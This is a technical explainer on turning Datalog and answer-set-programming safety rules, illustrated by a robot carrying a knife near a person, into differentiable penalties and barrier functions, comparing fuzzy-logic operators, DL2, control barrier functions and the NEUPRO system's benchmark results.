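# Compiling logical safety constraints into differentiable penalties and barrier functions

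## Logic programs, safety constraints and barriers

A logical safety constraint is a formal rule that forbids certain situations. Engineers write such rules in logic programming languages such as Datalog and answer-set programming (ASP), where a computer can apply them and a person can trace every verdict back to the facts that produced it. The robots and software agents that ought to obey the rules increasingly run on neural networks, which engineers train by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect a measure of error (the loss), then shifts every parameter slightly to lower it. A rule that outputs only "satisfied" or "violated" is of no use for this, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the output unchanged.

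Compiling the constraint means translating it into a smooth function that replaces the yes-or-no answer. The function can serve as a penalty during training, or as a barrier function that keeps the system away from forbidden situations. Much of the difficulty is in preserving the safety claim, since an exact rule may become a number that only tends to be low when things are safe. The rule that a robot must not hold a sharp object near a person is enough to show most of the problems.

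### Rules, facts and chaining

The basic unit of a logic program is the atom: a predicate (the name of a property or relation) followed by the things it applies to, as in `near(knife,ann)`. Lower-case words name particular objects, and capital letters are variables. An atom without variables is a ground atom. A rule has a head, the sign `:-` and a body, and reads from right to left: if every atom in the body is true, so is the head. Three rules express the robot's constraint:

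```
holding(O) :- gripped(O).
holding(O) :- on(O,T), holding(T).
violation  :- holding(O), sharp(O), near(O,P), person(P).
```

The robot holds whatever its gripper has closed on. It also holds anything that lies on something it holds, and since `holding` occurs on both sides of the second rule, that rule covers stacks of any height. The third rule derives the atom `violation` when the robot holds a sharp object near a person. (An engineer who left out the second rule would have a program that never flags a knife on a carried tray. Making the rules differentiable does nothing to repair an omission like that.)

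These are Datalog rules. Datalog forbids function symbols, which would let a program keep building new objects from old ones, such as `lid(box)` and then `lid(lid(box))`. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, adopt this restriction because it makes the language decidable. With finitely many objects and no way to make more, a program can derive only finitely many ground atoms, so the derivation always stops.

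Now take a scene with five facts:

```
gripped(tray).  on(knife,tray).  sharp(knife).  near(knife,ann).  person(ann).
```

Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats. In the first round, the first rule, with `tray` for O, yields `holding(tray)`. In the second, the rule about stacks, with `knife` for O and `tray` for T, yields `holding(knife)`. In the third, the last rule, with `knife` for O and `ann` for P, yields `violation`, so the program correctly flags the scene even though the gripper never touched the knife. A fourth round adds nothing, so the procedure ends.

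Grounding replaces the variables of a rule with every possible combination of objects. With three objects (tray, knife, ann), the first rule has 3 ground versions and the other two have 9 each, for a total of 21. Many are nonsensical, such as `holding(ann) :- on(ann,knife), holding(knife)`, and a good grounder drops those whose bodies can never become true. The count grows quickly with the number of objects and variables.

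Backward chaining runs the other way, from a question to the facts. To test `violation`, the procedure finds the rule with that head and tries to prove the four atoms in its body. For `holding(O)` it may try the gripper rule first, which gives O = tray, but then `sharp(tray)` fails and it has to backtrack. The stacking rule gives O = knife and T = tray, which leaves `holding(tray)` to prove, and that follows from the fact `gripped(tray)`. The remaining atoms are all facts about the knife and Ann. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) describes this as an and/or search, in which any one rule may prove the goal, but every atom in the chosen rule's body must be proved.

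Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusions on a logic program with strict true-or-false values, but their differentiable versions are separate systems with different weaknesses. Evans and Grefenstette made forward chaining differentiable in differentiable ILP (∂ILP), which learns rules by gradient descent. The Neural Theorem Prover (NTP), introduced by Rocktäschel and Riedel in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017), is a differentiable version of backward chaining. The NTP represents each symbol by a vector and lets two symbols match to the extent that their vectors are similar.

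### Integrity constraints, "not" and answer sets

In ASP an engineer can state the same prohibition as an integrity constraint, a rule with no head:

```
:- holding(O), sharp(O), near(O,P), person(P).
```

The Datalog version derives an atom and leaves it to other software to react. An integrity constraint instead discards every candidate solution in which its body is true. Replacing the fact `gripped(tray)` with the line `{ gripped(tray) }.` leaves the ASP solver free to make the atom true or false. This gives two candidates, one in which the robot grips the tray and therefore holds the knife, and one in which it doesn't grip the tray. The constraint removes the first. Potassco, which develops the ASP solver clingo, gives a similar example in which two birds may each fly or not, and a constraint removes the candidates in which the penguin flies. If `gripped(tray)` remains a fact, the constraint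 removes the only candidate and the program has no solution. That result is useful for planning the robot's next task, but much less useful when the robot is already holding the tray.

In ASP, `not` before an atom means that nothing derives that atom. Suppose the rules permit a sheathed knife, and the engineer adds `not sheathed(O)` to the constraint. If the camera overlooks the sheath, the result is a false alarm. An error is more dangerous with a permission such as `may_move :- not person_nearby.`, because the rule permits the movement if the camera overlooks Ann. ASP also has strong negation, which requires a derivation that the atom is false. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) combine the two in *NeurASP*, an extension of ASP that takes in the outputs of neural networks. Their program concludes by default that a person in a photograph is smaller than a car, unless other rules explicitly derive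 that this is false. This exception lets the program recognise toy cars.

Plain forward chaining fails once rules contain `not`, because an atom that looked underivable in one round may be derived in the next. ASP therefore guesses a solution and checks it. *Towards end-to-end ASP computation* (Sato, Takemura and Inoue, 2023) describes the check for a guess I, which is a set of atoms assumed to be true. The check first deletes every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom a in I, then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The resulting program has no negation, so forward chaining can compute its consequences. If they are exactly the atoms in I, then I is an answer set, also known as a stable model.

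The two rules `stop :- not go.` and `go :- not stop.` form a program with two answer sets, whereas a Datalog program always has a single set of consequences. For the guess {stop}, the check deletes the second rule and reduces the first to the fact `stop`. The only consequence is then `stop`, which matches the guess, so the guess passes. By symmetry, {go} also passes. The guess {stop, go} fails because the check deletes both rules, leaving no consequences.

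A weaker notion than stability causes a good deal of trouble later. Read the rules for each atom as an "if and only if": the atom is true exactly when at least one of its rules has a true body. Any assignment that satisfies this reading is a supported model. Consider the loop

```
p :- q.
q :- p.
```

The if-and-only-if reading requires only that p and q have the same truth value, so there are two supported models, one with both atoms false and one with both true. Only the first is stable, because forward chaining from no facts derives no atoms. In the second, p and q are each true only because the other is, and no fact establishes either. If p and q were safety interlocks that each reported "clear" because the other did, a designer would want to exclude this model.

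The rule about stacks can also produce such a loop. Suppose the gripper is empty, but a faulty vision system reports that the tray is on a box and the box is on the tray. Then there is a supported model in which the robot holds both. Sato and colleagues note that the two notions coincide when no atom depends on itself through a chain of positive conditions. Real objects do not rest on each other in circles, so an error-free list of facts avoids the problem, but a neural network that assigns every pair of objects some small score for `on` reintroduces it.

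It also matters when numerical optimisation replaces the solver. Sato and colleagues count how many of each atom's rules have true bodies, cap the count at one, and compare it with the atom's own value. The resulting cost is zero exactly for supported models, including the both-true model of the loop. To exclude that model, they add loop formulas, which *Properties and Applications of Programs with Monotone and Convex Constraints* (2011) credits to Lin and Zhao. A loop formula lets the atoms of a loop be true only if some rule from outside the loop supports one of them. A program can have exponentially many loop formulas, so Sato and colleagues use heuristics to select some of them, which makes the gradient less accurate.

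### From true and false to truth scores

Suppose a network estimates from a camera image whether the knife is near Ann, and the software counts `near(knife,ann)` as true when the estimate exceeds 0.5. With the other four facts fixed, `violation` is false for estimates up to 0.5 and true above that. It is a step function of the estimate, with zero slope on both sides of the jump and no defined slope at the jump. The rule therefore gives zero gradient whether the network outputs 0.51 or 0.99. Evans and Grefenstette face the same obstacle in learning rules, where a flag switches each candidate rule on or off. They replace the flags with continuous quantities that gradient descent can adjust.

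On the perception side, the usual remedy is the neural predicate, whose truth score for each ground atom is a neural network's output, a number from 0 to 1. *DeepProbLog* (2018) added neural predicates to a probabilistic relative of Prolog, using networks that output a probability for each of several possible values. The longer account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), also describes a simpler form, the neural fact, in which a single network output is the probability of a single ground atom, such as one stating that two images are similar. Yang and colleagues add neural predicates to ASP and forbid network-supplied atoms in the heads of rules. Networks then supply `near` and `sharp`, and only the rules can derive `holding` and `violation`.

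In their paper on *CPUNeSy*, a system that controls which facts a language model may pass to a symbolic reasoner, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe that DeepProbLog, NeurASP and related systems each make a different fragment of logic differentiable or probabilistic. A result about one of these systems therefore may not hold for another.

The running example uses the following truth scores from here on. Every other perceptual atom, such as `gripped(knife)`, scores 0.

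| Ground atom | What a sensor or network has to judge | Truth score |
|---|---|---|
| `gripped(tray)` | the gripper has closed on the tray | 0.9 |
| `on(knife,tray)` | the knife lies on the tray | 0.8 |
| `sharp(knife)` | the knife is sharp | 0.95 |
| `near(knife,ann)` | the knife is near Ann | 0.5 |
| `person(ann)` | Ann is a person | 1 |

The score of 0.5 could be a probability, meaning even odds that the knife is within the forbidden distance. It could also be a degree, meaning that the knife is certainly at a middling distance and counts as half near. Arithmetic that suits one reading can be wrong for the other, and published methods do not always make clear which reading applies. The methods all use scores like these to compute a score for `violation`, called the violation score.

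### Penalties, log barriers and control barrier functions

People often confuse the names of three devices that use such a number: the penalty, the log barrier and the control barrier function. A penalty adds a finite amount to the loss, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If the robot finishes its task much faster by carrying the knife past Ann, the lowest total loss may include the violation. A log barrier, which comes from optimisation, is also added to the loss, but it grows without bound as the constrained quantity approaches its limit from the permitted side, and it is undefined beyond the limit. An optimiser that starts on the permitted side and takes sufficiently careful steps therefore stays there. A control barrier function, which comes from control theory, is a function of the system's physical state that is non-negative wherever the state counts as safe. At every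 moment the controller must choose an action that keeps the function from falling too fast, with less leeway the closer the function is to zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the central theorem. If the function meets some regularity conditions, a sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this requirement on actions keeps the system in the safe set for as long as the motion continues.

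The confusion between log barriers and control barrier functions has historical roots. Ames and colleagues trace the word "barrier" to the optimisation literature, where people add barrier functions to costs to keep solutions out of undesirable regions. The first control barrier functions went to infinity at the boundary, much as a log barrier does. The current kind stays finite and remains defined outside the safe set, so a controller can steer back after noise or a modelling error has pushed the system out. The safety theorem for control barrier functions needs equations for how the state responds to actions. A log barrier on the violation score involves no such equations, so it provides no guarantee about the robot's movements.

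### Whether a complete system exists

Turning a Datalog or ASP rule into a barrier with a guarantee requires combining parts that different groups published separately, mostly for other purposes. As of October 2026, four arXiv searches found no system that joins ∂ILP or an NTP to a barrier function. The searches did not cover the wider web or news, so an industrial or unindexed system could exist.

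*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, the closest related work in subject. NEUPRO runs a soft version of forward chaining over hand-written safety rules and uses labels of the form "this scene satisfies rule 3" to train the network that scores the atoms. In one test, which is almost the same as the running example, holding a sharp object close to a person is unsafe and holding a blunt one in the same position is safe. NEUPRO classified both kinds of scene with perfect accuracy across five test groups. Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, scored 0.04 on the sharp objects and 0.96 on the blunt ones, so it must have labelled nearly everything safe. With the rules in its prompt, it reached 0.60 on the sharp objects.

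That comparison somewhat favors NEUPRO, because Ye and colleagues trained it on this kind of scene but used Qwen3.5 without fine-tuning. In their broader test on closeness, an ordinary classifier trained only for that task scored 0.98, compared with 1.0 for NEUPRO. NEUPRO's main advantage seems to be that it can show which atoms and which rule led to a verdict, and that predicates learned for one rule can be reused in another. Ye and colleagues prove no guarantees in the main text, and they mention control barrier functions only as related work. The system judges single still images, and they leave the consequences of an action over time to future research.

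Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, use an NTP to check the plans of a language model that tends to propose plausible but unsound steps. They claim a provable guarantee that a plan is valid with respect to the agent's learned world model. A valid plan can still be unsafe if that model is incomplete. For example, if the model has no record of Ann, a plan that carries the knife past her can be valid.

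Control theorists have started from barrier functions rather than logic programs. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask a large language model which spatial relations are unsafe for the object in the robot's hand. For a cup of water and a laptop, the output is "above". Their software then fits a smooth surface around the forbidden region, stretching the laptop's shape upwards, and turns the surface into a control barrier function that corrects the robot's commands. The framework can also make the robot more cautious when it holds a knife. An invariance argument supports the barrier, but the constraints come from a language model's list rather than a logic program, so the guarantee is only as good as that list and the fitted surfaces.

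Barrier functions can also encode logical structure. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, build a single smooth function out of constraints joined by "and", "or" and negation, and *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends this to conditions on how many of a given number of constraints must hold. *BarrierNet* (2021) makes the barrier a trainable layer of a neural network, with a guarantee relative to user-defined safe sets. All of this work starts from constraints on a known state, such as positions and distances, whereas a neural predicate takes pixels as input and outputs a score with no equation of motion. No published guarantee was found for combining barrier functions with neural predicates.

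Researchers also disagree about which part of the system should enforce the constraints. Some replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on truth scores and train the network to keep the violation score low. DeepProbLog and NeurASP compute the exact probability that a constraint holds, given the network's outputs. Evans and Grefenstette, like Rocktäschel and Riedel, learn rules from data, whereas Ye and colleagues insist that the responsible institution should choose the safety rules. Researchers who work on control barrier functions or on shields, which block or reweight actions according to a safety specification, would rather stop the unsafe action at run time than rely on training to prevent it. The disagreement is about whether a low penalty means that the robot obeys the rule, and whether any of the methods can handle the number of rules and objects in a real workplace.

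## Turning Datalog rules into graded penalties

The least disruptive of these approaches keeps the engineer's rules as they are and changes only how the software computes "and" and "or". The argument for it is largely practical, since multiplying a few scores takes very little compute, a GPU can do it for a large batch of images at once, and no logic solver has to run inside the training loop. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) say the key difference between their system and DeepProbLog or NeurASP is that theirs supports batch computation and is fully differentiable, and they credit these features with making it scale to large datasets.

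The penalty also fits into an existing training set-up. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) write the total loss as a weighted sum of the usual prediction loss and a constraint loss, so the engineer adds one term and chooses its weight. The rules also stay readable, unlike an ordinary learned cost function.

### Compiling the three rules

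Compilation starts with grounding. For the tray, the knife and Ann, the robot's three rules have 21 ground versions, which involve 31 ground atoms. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) describes NEUMANN, a system that stores such a program as a graph. The graph has one node for each ground atom and one for each ground rule. Edges lead from the atoms in a rule's body to the rule, and from the rule to the atom in its head.

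One round of soft forward chaining passes scores along these edges. Each rule node combines the scores of its body atoms with a soft "and". Each atom node then combines the scores of all the rules that derive it, together with its own previous score, using a soft "or". The software repeats this for T rounds and reads off the score of `violation`. (NEUMANN also multiplies each rule by a weight that it can learn. For rules that an expert has fixed, the weight is simply 1.)

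NEUMANN's graph uses less memory than the table in earlier differentiable forward reasoners, including ∂ILP. The table pairs every ground atom with every ground rule, so its memory use grows with the product of the two counts, while the graph's grows with their sum. The robot's small program would need 651 table cells or 52 graph nodes, a negligible difference. With 30 objects, the same three rules give 1,921 ground atoms and 1,830 ground rules, which would need about 3.5 million cells or 3,751 nodes.

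With the product as "and", the running example goes as follows. In the first round, `holding(tray)` takes the score of `gripped(tray)`, which is 0.9. In the second, `holding(knife)` becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The third round gives the violation score:

v = 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.342

The usual penalty is −ln(1 − v), which is about 0.42 here. It is close to v when v is small and rises ever more steeply as v approaches 1. Because it becomes infinite only at v = 1, it acts as a barrier against a violation that is certain and is a finite penalty otherwise.

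Ordinary forward chaining stops when no new atoms follow, but in the soft version the engineer has to choose the number of rounds, T, beforehand, and it is easy to get wrong. With T = 2, the violation score in this scene is zero, however high the network's confidence about the knife, because `holding(knife)` gets its score too late for the third rule to use it. A knife on a plate on a tray needs four rounds. The stacking rule was meant to cover stacks of any height, but the compiled version covers only up to T − 2 objects on top of the one in the gripper.

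Merging the rounds can cause a similar problem. One common soft "or" is the probabilistic sum, x + y − xy, which gives the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs. A program that uses it to merge an atom's old score with its newly derived one counts the same evidence again in every round. The score of `holding(tray)` then climbs from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 without any new reading from the gripper sensor. Taking the larger of the old and new scores avoids this.

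### How "and" distributes the gradient

The product is one of several functions, called t-norms, that could stand in for "and". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) defines a t-norm as a function of two truth scores that is commutative, associative and monotonic and returns a when its inputs are 1 and a. All t-norms agree when each input is either 0 or 1, but between those values their outputs differ a lot and their slopes differ even more. The minimum returns the lower score. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(a + b − 1, 0), starts at 1, subtracts the amount by which each input falls short of 1, and returns 0 if the result is negative.

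The table gives the results for the robot's scene. Its last five rows list the slope of v with respect to each input. Dividing each slope by 1 − v gives the corresponding slope of the penalty.

| | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| `holding(knife)` | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Violation score v | 0.342 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Penalty −ln(1 − v) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Slope in `gripped(tray)` | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
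| Slope in `on(knife,tray)` | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope in `sharp(knife)` | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope in `near(knife,ann)` | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope in `person(ann)` | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |

With the product, every input receives some gradient, equal to v divided by that input's score, so the input with the lowest score has the largest gradient. Here that is `near(knife,ann)`, and moving the knife away is a sensible response. An input's gradient shrinks when the other conditions are nearly false. This is reasonable for a prohibition, since the distance to Ann hardly matters if the robot probably isn't holding the knife.

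The minimum sends the whole gradient to its smallest input, here `near(knife,ann)`. If Ann keeps walking alongside the robot, nothing the robot does changes the distance. Putting down the tray would end the danger, but the gradient with respect to `gripped(tray)` is zero, so the controller gets no signal to put it down. The gradient would move to another input, `on(knife,tray)`, only if `near(knife,ann)` rose above 0.8.

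Łukasiewicz gives all five inputs the same slope while their shortfalls total less than 1, and zero slope after that. The shortfalls now total 0.85, so if `near(knife,ann)` falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the violation score and every slope become zero, even though the estimated chance of a knife near Ann is still about one in three. The problem gets worse for longer rules. Flinkow and colleagues note that with two inputs the gradient vanishes on half of the possible combinations. With five inputs it is nonzero on only 1 in 120, because the volume where five shortfalls total less than 1 is 1/5!. With ten conditions, the violation score is zero even when each condition scores 0.9.

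If the scores are probabilities and we don't know whether the five conditions tend to hold together, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5. The Łukasiewicz value is the lower limit, the minimum is the upper limit, and the product is the value for independent conditions. A cautious engineer would therefore prefer the minimum for judging a scene, although its gradients make it a poor choice for training. Because the t-norms give different values, a threshold such as "stop if v exceeds 0.3" is meaningful only if the engineer specifies which one produced v.

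In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to establish which properties the common choices have. Shadow-lifting requires a conjunction's score to rise when any one of its parts improves. The minimum lacks this property, since 0.1 and 0.9 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.2. Idempotence means that "a and a" scores the same as a. The product lacks this property, so accidentally writing `sharp(O)` twice in the robot's rule lowers v from 0.342 to about 0.325. None of the six logics the paper compares is idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

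They also find Łukasiewicz unsound, meaning a formula can receive the score for "true" when it is false in ordinary logic. Its version of "or" is min(a + b, 1), so two comparisons that both fail narrowly, scoring 0.5 each, combine to a full 1. In a penalty, two near misses would then count as a certain violation.

Multiplying many small scores soon produces numbers too small for the hardware. *logLTN* (2023) avoids this by using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Logarithms make negation awkward, so the engineer has to rewrite each formula until "not" applies only to single atoms. The prohibition "not (holding and sharp and near and person)" becomes "not holding or not sharp or not near or not person", and *logLTN* uses the maximum for "or". The robot's constraint then scores 0.5, with a penalty of 0.69, the same as with the minimum. An engineer who chose the method for its product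 would therefore get a gradient only on `near(knife,ann)`.

### "Or" over many groundings

A workplace has many objects and people, and the robot violates its rule if any combination of them makes the body true. The hard maximum over these groundings passes a gradient only to the worst one. The usual smooth replacement is log-sum-exp:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ ln(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ))

Here γ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. Every grounding receives part of the gradient, and those with higher scores receive more. However, the smoothing introduces a systematic error. If all n groundings have the same score x, the sum is n times exp(x/γ), and the soft maximum is x + γ ln n instead of x. In general, the soft maximum lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus γ ln n (*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*,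 2026).

So harmless groundings can raise the violation score simply by being numerous. The following table compares the options for one rule.

| Scores of the groundings | Maximum | Probabilistic sum | Log-sum-exp, γ = 0.1 | Log-sum-exp, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.342, eight at 0 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.342 |
| Nine at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.022 |
| One hundred at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 0.471 | 0.056 |

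The second row is the most awkward because a scene in which no grounding has any support still gets a violation score of 0.22 with γ = 0.1. A grounder could drop impossible combinations beforehand, but few would qualify in practice because a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. Lowering γ fixes most of the error but brings back the defect of the hard maximum, where nearly all the gradient goes to the highest-scoring grounding.

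Zeros don't change the probabilistic sum, but many small scores can make it large. If one hundred groundings each score 0.01 and are independent, a violation is more likely than not. But if they all come from one doubtful detection of Ann, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which the sum counts a hundred times.

Subtracting γ ln n would keep the score from exceeding the true maximum, but the score could then fall far below it. In the first row, with γ = 0.1, it would drop from 0.365 to 0.145, so eight irrelevant combinations would hide more than half of a real risk. The uncorrected score errs by overstating the risk, which is the better error for a safety penalty.

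Shindo, Dhami and Kersting include a normaliser in their soft "or". It divides the scores only when one of them exceeds 1, so it keeps the outputs in range and doesn't change the 0.22 in the second row. The formulas in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) and in the paper on NEUMANN have no normaliser.

The error accumulates over repeated rounds. In the earlier example, a faulty vision system reports the tray on the box and the box on the tray while the gripper is empty. Soft forward chaining with the product and the hard maximum starts `holding` at zero for both objects, and the circular support never raises it. If the program instead merges old and new scores by log-sum-exp, as *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* does, each round adds γ ln 2 to both scores. With γ = 0.1, both reach 0.69 after ten rounds, when they should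 still be zero.

### Starting from measurements

All of this assumes a score for `near(knife,ann)`. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting compute a similar predicate by passing the distance between two objects through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot applies this function to (0.5 − d)/0.1, where d is the distance in metres. The score is then 0.5 at half a metre and changes most rapidly within about 10 centimetres of that distance. Moving the knife from 50 to 60 centimetres away lowers the score to 0.27 and the product penalty from 0.42 to 0.20.

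Such a curve is flat at both ends. This is harmless when the knife is far from Ann, but it is a problem when the knife is already touching her, where a strong gradient matters most. The score there is about 0.99, and the gradient moving the knife away from her is some 18 times weaker than at half a metre.

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by starting from the measurement itself. It turns each constraint into a loss from 0 upwards, where 0 means true and a larger number means a greater violation. Flinkow and colleagues list the translations:

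| Constraint | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
| x ≤ y | max(x − y, 0) |
| x ≠ y | a positive constant if x = y, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 has no separate operation for "not". It pushes negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not x ≤ y" becomes "y < x". When a constraint must hold for all inputs in a region, DL2 searches for the input that violates it most and trains on the input it finds. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) gives the example of a network output f that must stay between 5 and 10, for which the loss is max(0, 5 − f) + max(0, f − 10).

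In the same way, "the knife is at least 0.5 metres from Ann" has the loss max(0.5 − d, 0), where d is the distance. The slope is the same at 49 centimetres as at contact. The full constraint on a sharp object is met if the robot either keeps its distance or lets go. If f now stands for the grip force, the loss is max(f, 0) × max(0.5 − d, 0). A force of 10 newtons at 0.3 metres gives a loss of 2. If the programmer measures the distance in centimetres, the loss is 200, and the safety term weighs a hundred times as much against the robot's task. Flinkow and colleagues use a relative comparison for their fuzzy logics, so 21 ≤ 20 is as severe a violation as 21,000 ≤ 20,000.

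Someone also has to supply the distances and forces. DL2 has comparisons and connectives but no rules that derive new atoms, so the engineer must unfold `holding` by hand into all the ways of holding something before translating it. Once the knife is 0.5 metres away, both the loss and the gradient are zero, so training doesn't push the distance beyond that to leave a margin. Flinkow is working on a logic that also measures by how much a constraint holds, and whose gradient doesn't vanish there.

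### Lopsided gradients in "if … then"

The only way to satisfy a prohibition is to make its body false. Many safety rules instead require something, for example that the robot move slowly whenever it holds a sharp object near a person. The robot can satisfy such a rule by slowing down or by making the body less true. The choice of implication operator determines how much of the gradient goes to each option.

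van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. It is fairly sure that one object is a chair (0.9) and that another object is part of it (0.95), and it rates the part as a cushion at 0.5 and an armrest at 0.1. The background rule states that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. The sensible correction is to raise the score for "cushion". An optimiser could satisfy the rule equally well by doubting the chair.

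Suppose the body of the robot's rule scores a = 0.342, as before, and `slow` scores c = 0.1. The common implications then behave as follows.

| Implication | Formula | Truth of the requirement | Slope in `slow` | Slope in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.69 | 0.34 | −0.90 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.66 | 0 | −1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 0.76 | 1 | −1 |
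| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.29 | 2.92 | −0.85 |

With Reichenbach, the gradient toward making the rule's body less true is more than twice the gradient toward slowing down. If the penalty's gradient reaches the perception network, much of it trains the network to output that the knife isn't near Ann. Kleene-Dienes gives no gradient toward slowing down. An engineer can freeze the perception network so that only the controller learns from the penalty, but then the perception network learns nothing from the rule.

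The imbalance comes from the scores, not from a bias in the Reichenbach formula. In most scenes, most objects are not sharp, not in the gripper and not near anyone, so both sides of the rule are close to false. The Reichenbach slope in `slow` is a, which is then small, while the slope in the body has size 1 − c, which is large. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that all implications built from "not a, or c" (Reichenbach, Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz among those above) treat "if a then c" and "if not c then not a" alike.

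Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that many operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for learning. They propose sigmoidal implications, which pass an existing implication through an S-shaped curve to improve its derivatives. In their semi-supervised experiments, where only some of the images have labels, the largest gains over an ordinary classifier came from combinations of operators that break the usual laws of logic. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) favours the probabilistic sum for "or", the Reichenbach implication, and the sum of logarithms for "all". The robot's penalty fits this choice for "all", because adding up −ln(1 − v) over many scenes gives the negative logarithm of the product of all the 1 − v.

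Mixing operators in this way weakens the original appeal of the approach. The rules are still the ones the engineer wrote, but two logically equivalent formulas may receive different scores and move the network's weights in different directions, so anyone reviewing the rules would also have to review the arithmetic.

### NEUPRO and the REASON dataset

Ye and colleagues test graded penalties on robot safety rules most directly. In NEUPRO, an existing object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects in a photograph, and a small trainable network turns their features into truth scores for atoms such as "the robot holds the scissors". For the expert-written rules, the system computes "not" as 1 − x, "and" as the product and "or" as log-sum-exp. It performs these steps only once for each image, so the published procedure would not cover a rule like the one about stacks, which needs repeated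 rounds. The system would detect that the robot is holding the knife on the tray only if the network recognised this from the picture.

Training compares NEUPRO's scores with the rule labels using cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Unlike a pure penalty, this loss rises when the network misses a violation as well as when it raises a false alarm, so the network can't minimize it by classifying every knife as far away. Because the gradient passes through the rules, the network can learn what "near" means without a label for every pair of objects.

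Ye and colleagues collected the photographs themselves for their REASON dataset, which covers seven tasks with a real robot, including objects too near a table edge, objects held above a laptop and sharp objects pointing at a person. They compare NEUPRO with a "black-box" classifier, trained separately for each task, and with two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-VL2 (4 billion). The figures are accuracies, and "with rules" means the prompt contained the task's rules.

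| Task | NEUPRO | Black-box classifier | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 with rules | DeepSeek-VL2 | DeepSeek-VL2 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Above | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Collision | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
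| Close | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Pointing | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tasks | 0.92 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The black-box classifier is the more informative comparison, because it learned from the same kind of images. NEUPRO beats it clearly on occlusion and nearness. The gap is 4 points or less on three tasks, and there is none on the cabinet task. On pointing it is 6 points, which is smaller than the spread between test groups. Both vision-language models are small by the standards of 2026. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so DeepSeek-VL2's 0.21 on closeness suggests a systematic misreading of the task. Putting the rules in the prompt made Qwen3.5 worse on collision and pointing.

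When one NEUPRO model handles all seven tasks, its accuracy is 0.92, compared with an average of 0.98 for the seven separate figures. The combined model therefore gives the wrong verdict on about one scene in twelve. That seems too many for a safety monitor, and the combined setting is the one that resembles a real workplace.

The perfect scores also rest on few images. Ye and colleagues tested each of eight learned predicates on five images. A predicate that fails on one image in five would score perfectly on this test about a third of the time. In the test with sharp and blunt objects, every reported mean is a multiple of 0.04, as five groups of five images would produce. If so, a score of 1.0 means 25 correct answers out of 25, which is compatible with a true error rate of around 11%. The same test relies on background knowledge about which objects are sharp. NEUPRO can miss a violation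 if that knowledge omits an object or if Grounding DINO fails to detect the object.

Predicate reuse is a better argument for keeping the rules explicit. Ye and colleagues' predicates remained accurate when moved from one task to another and when applied to objects absent from the training images.

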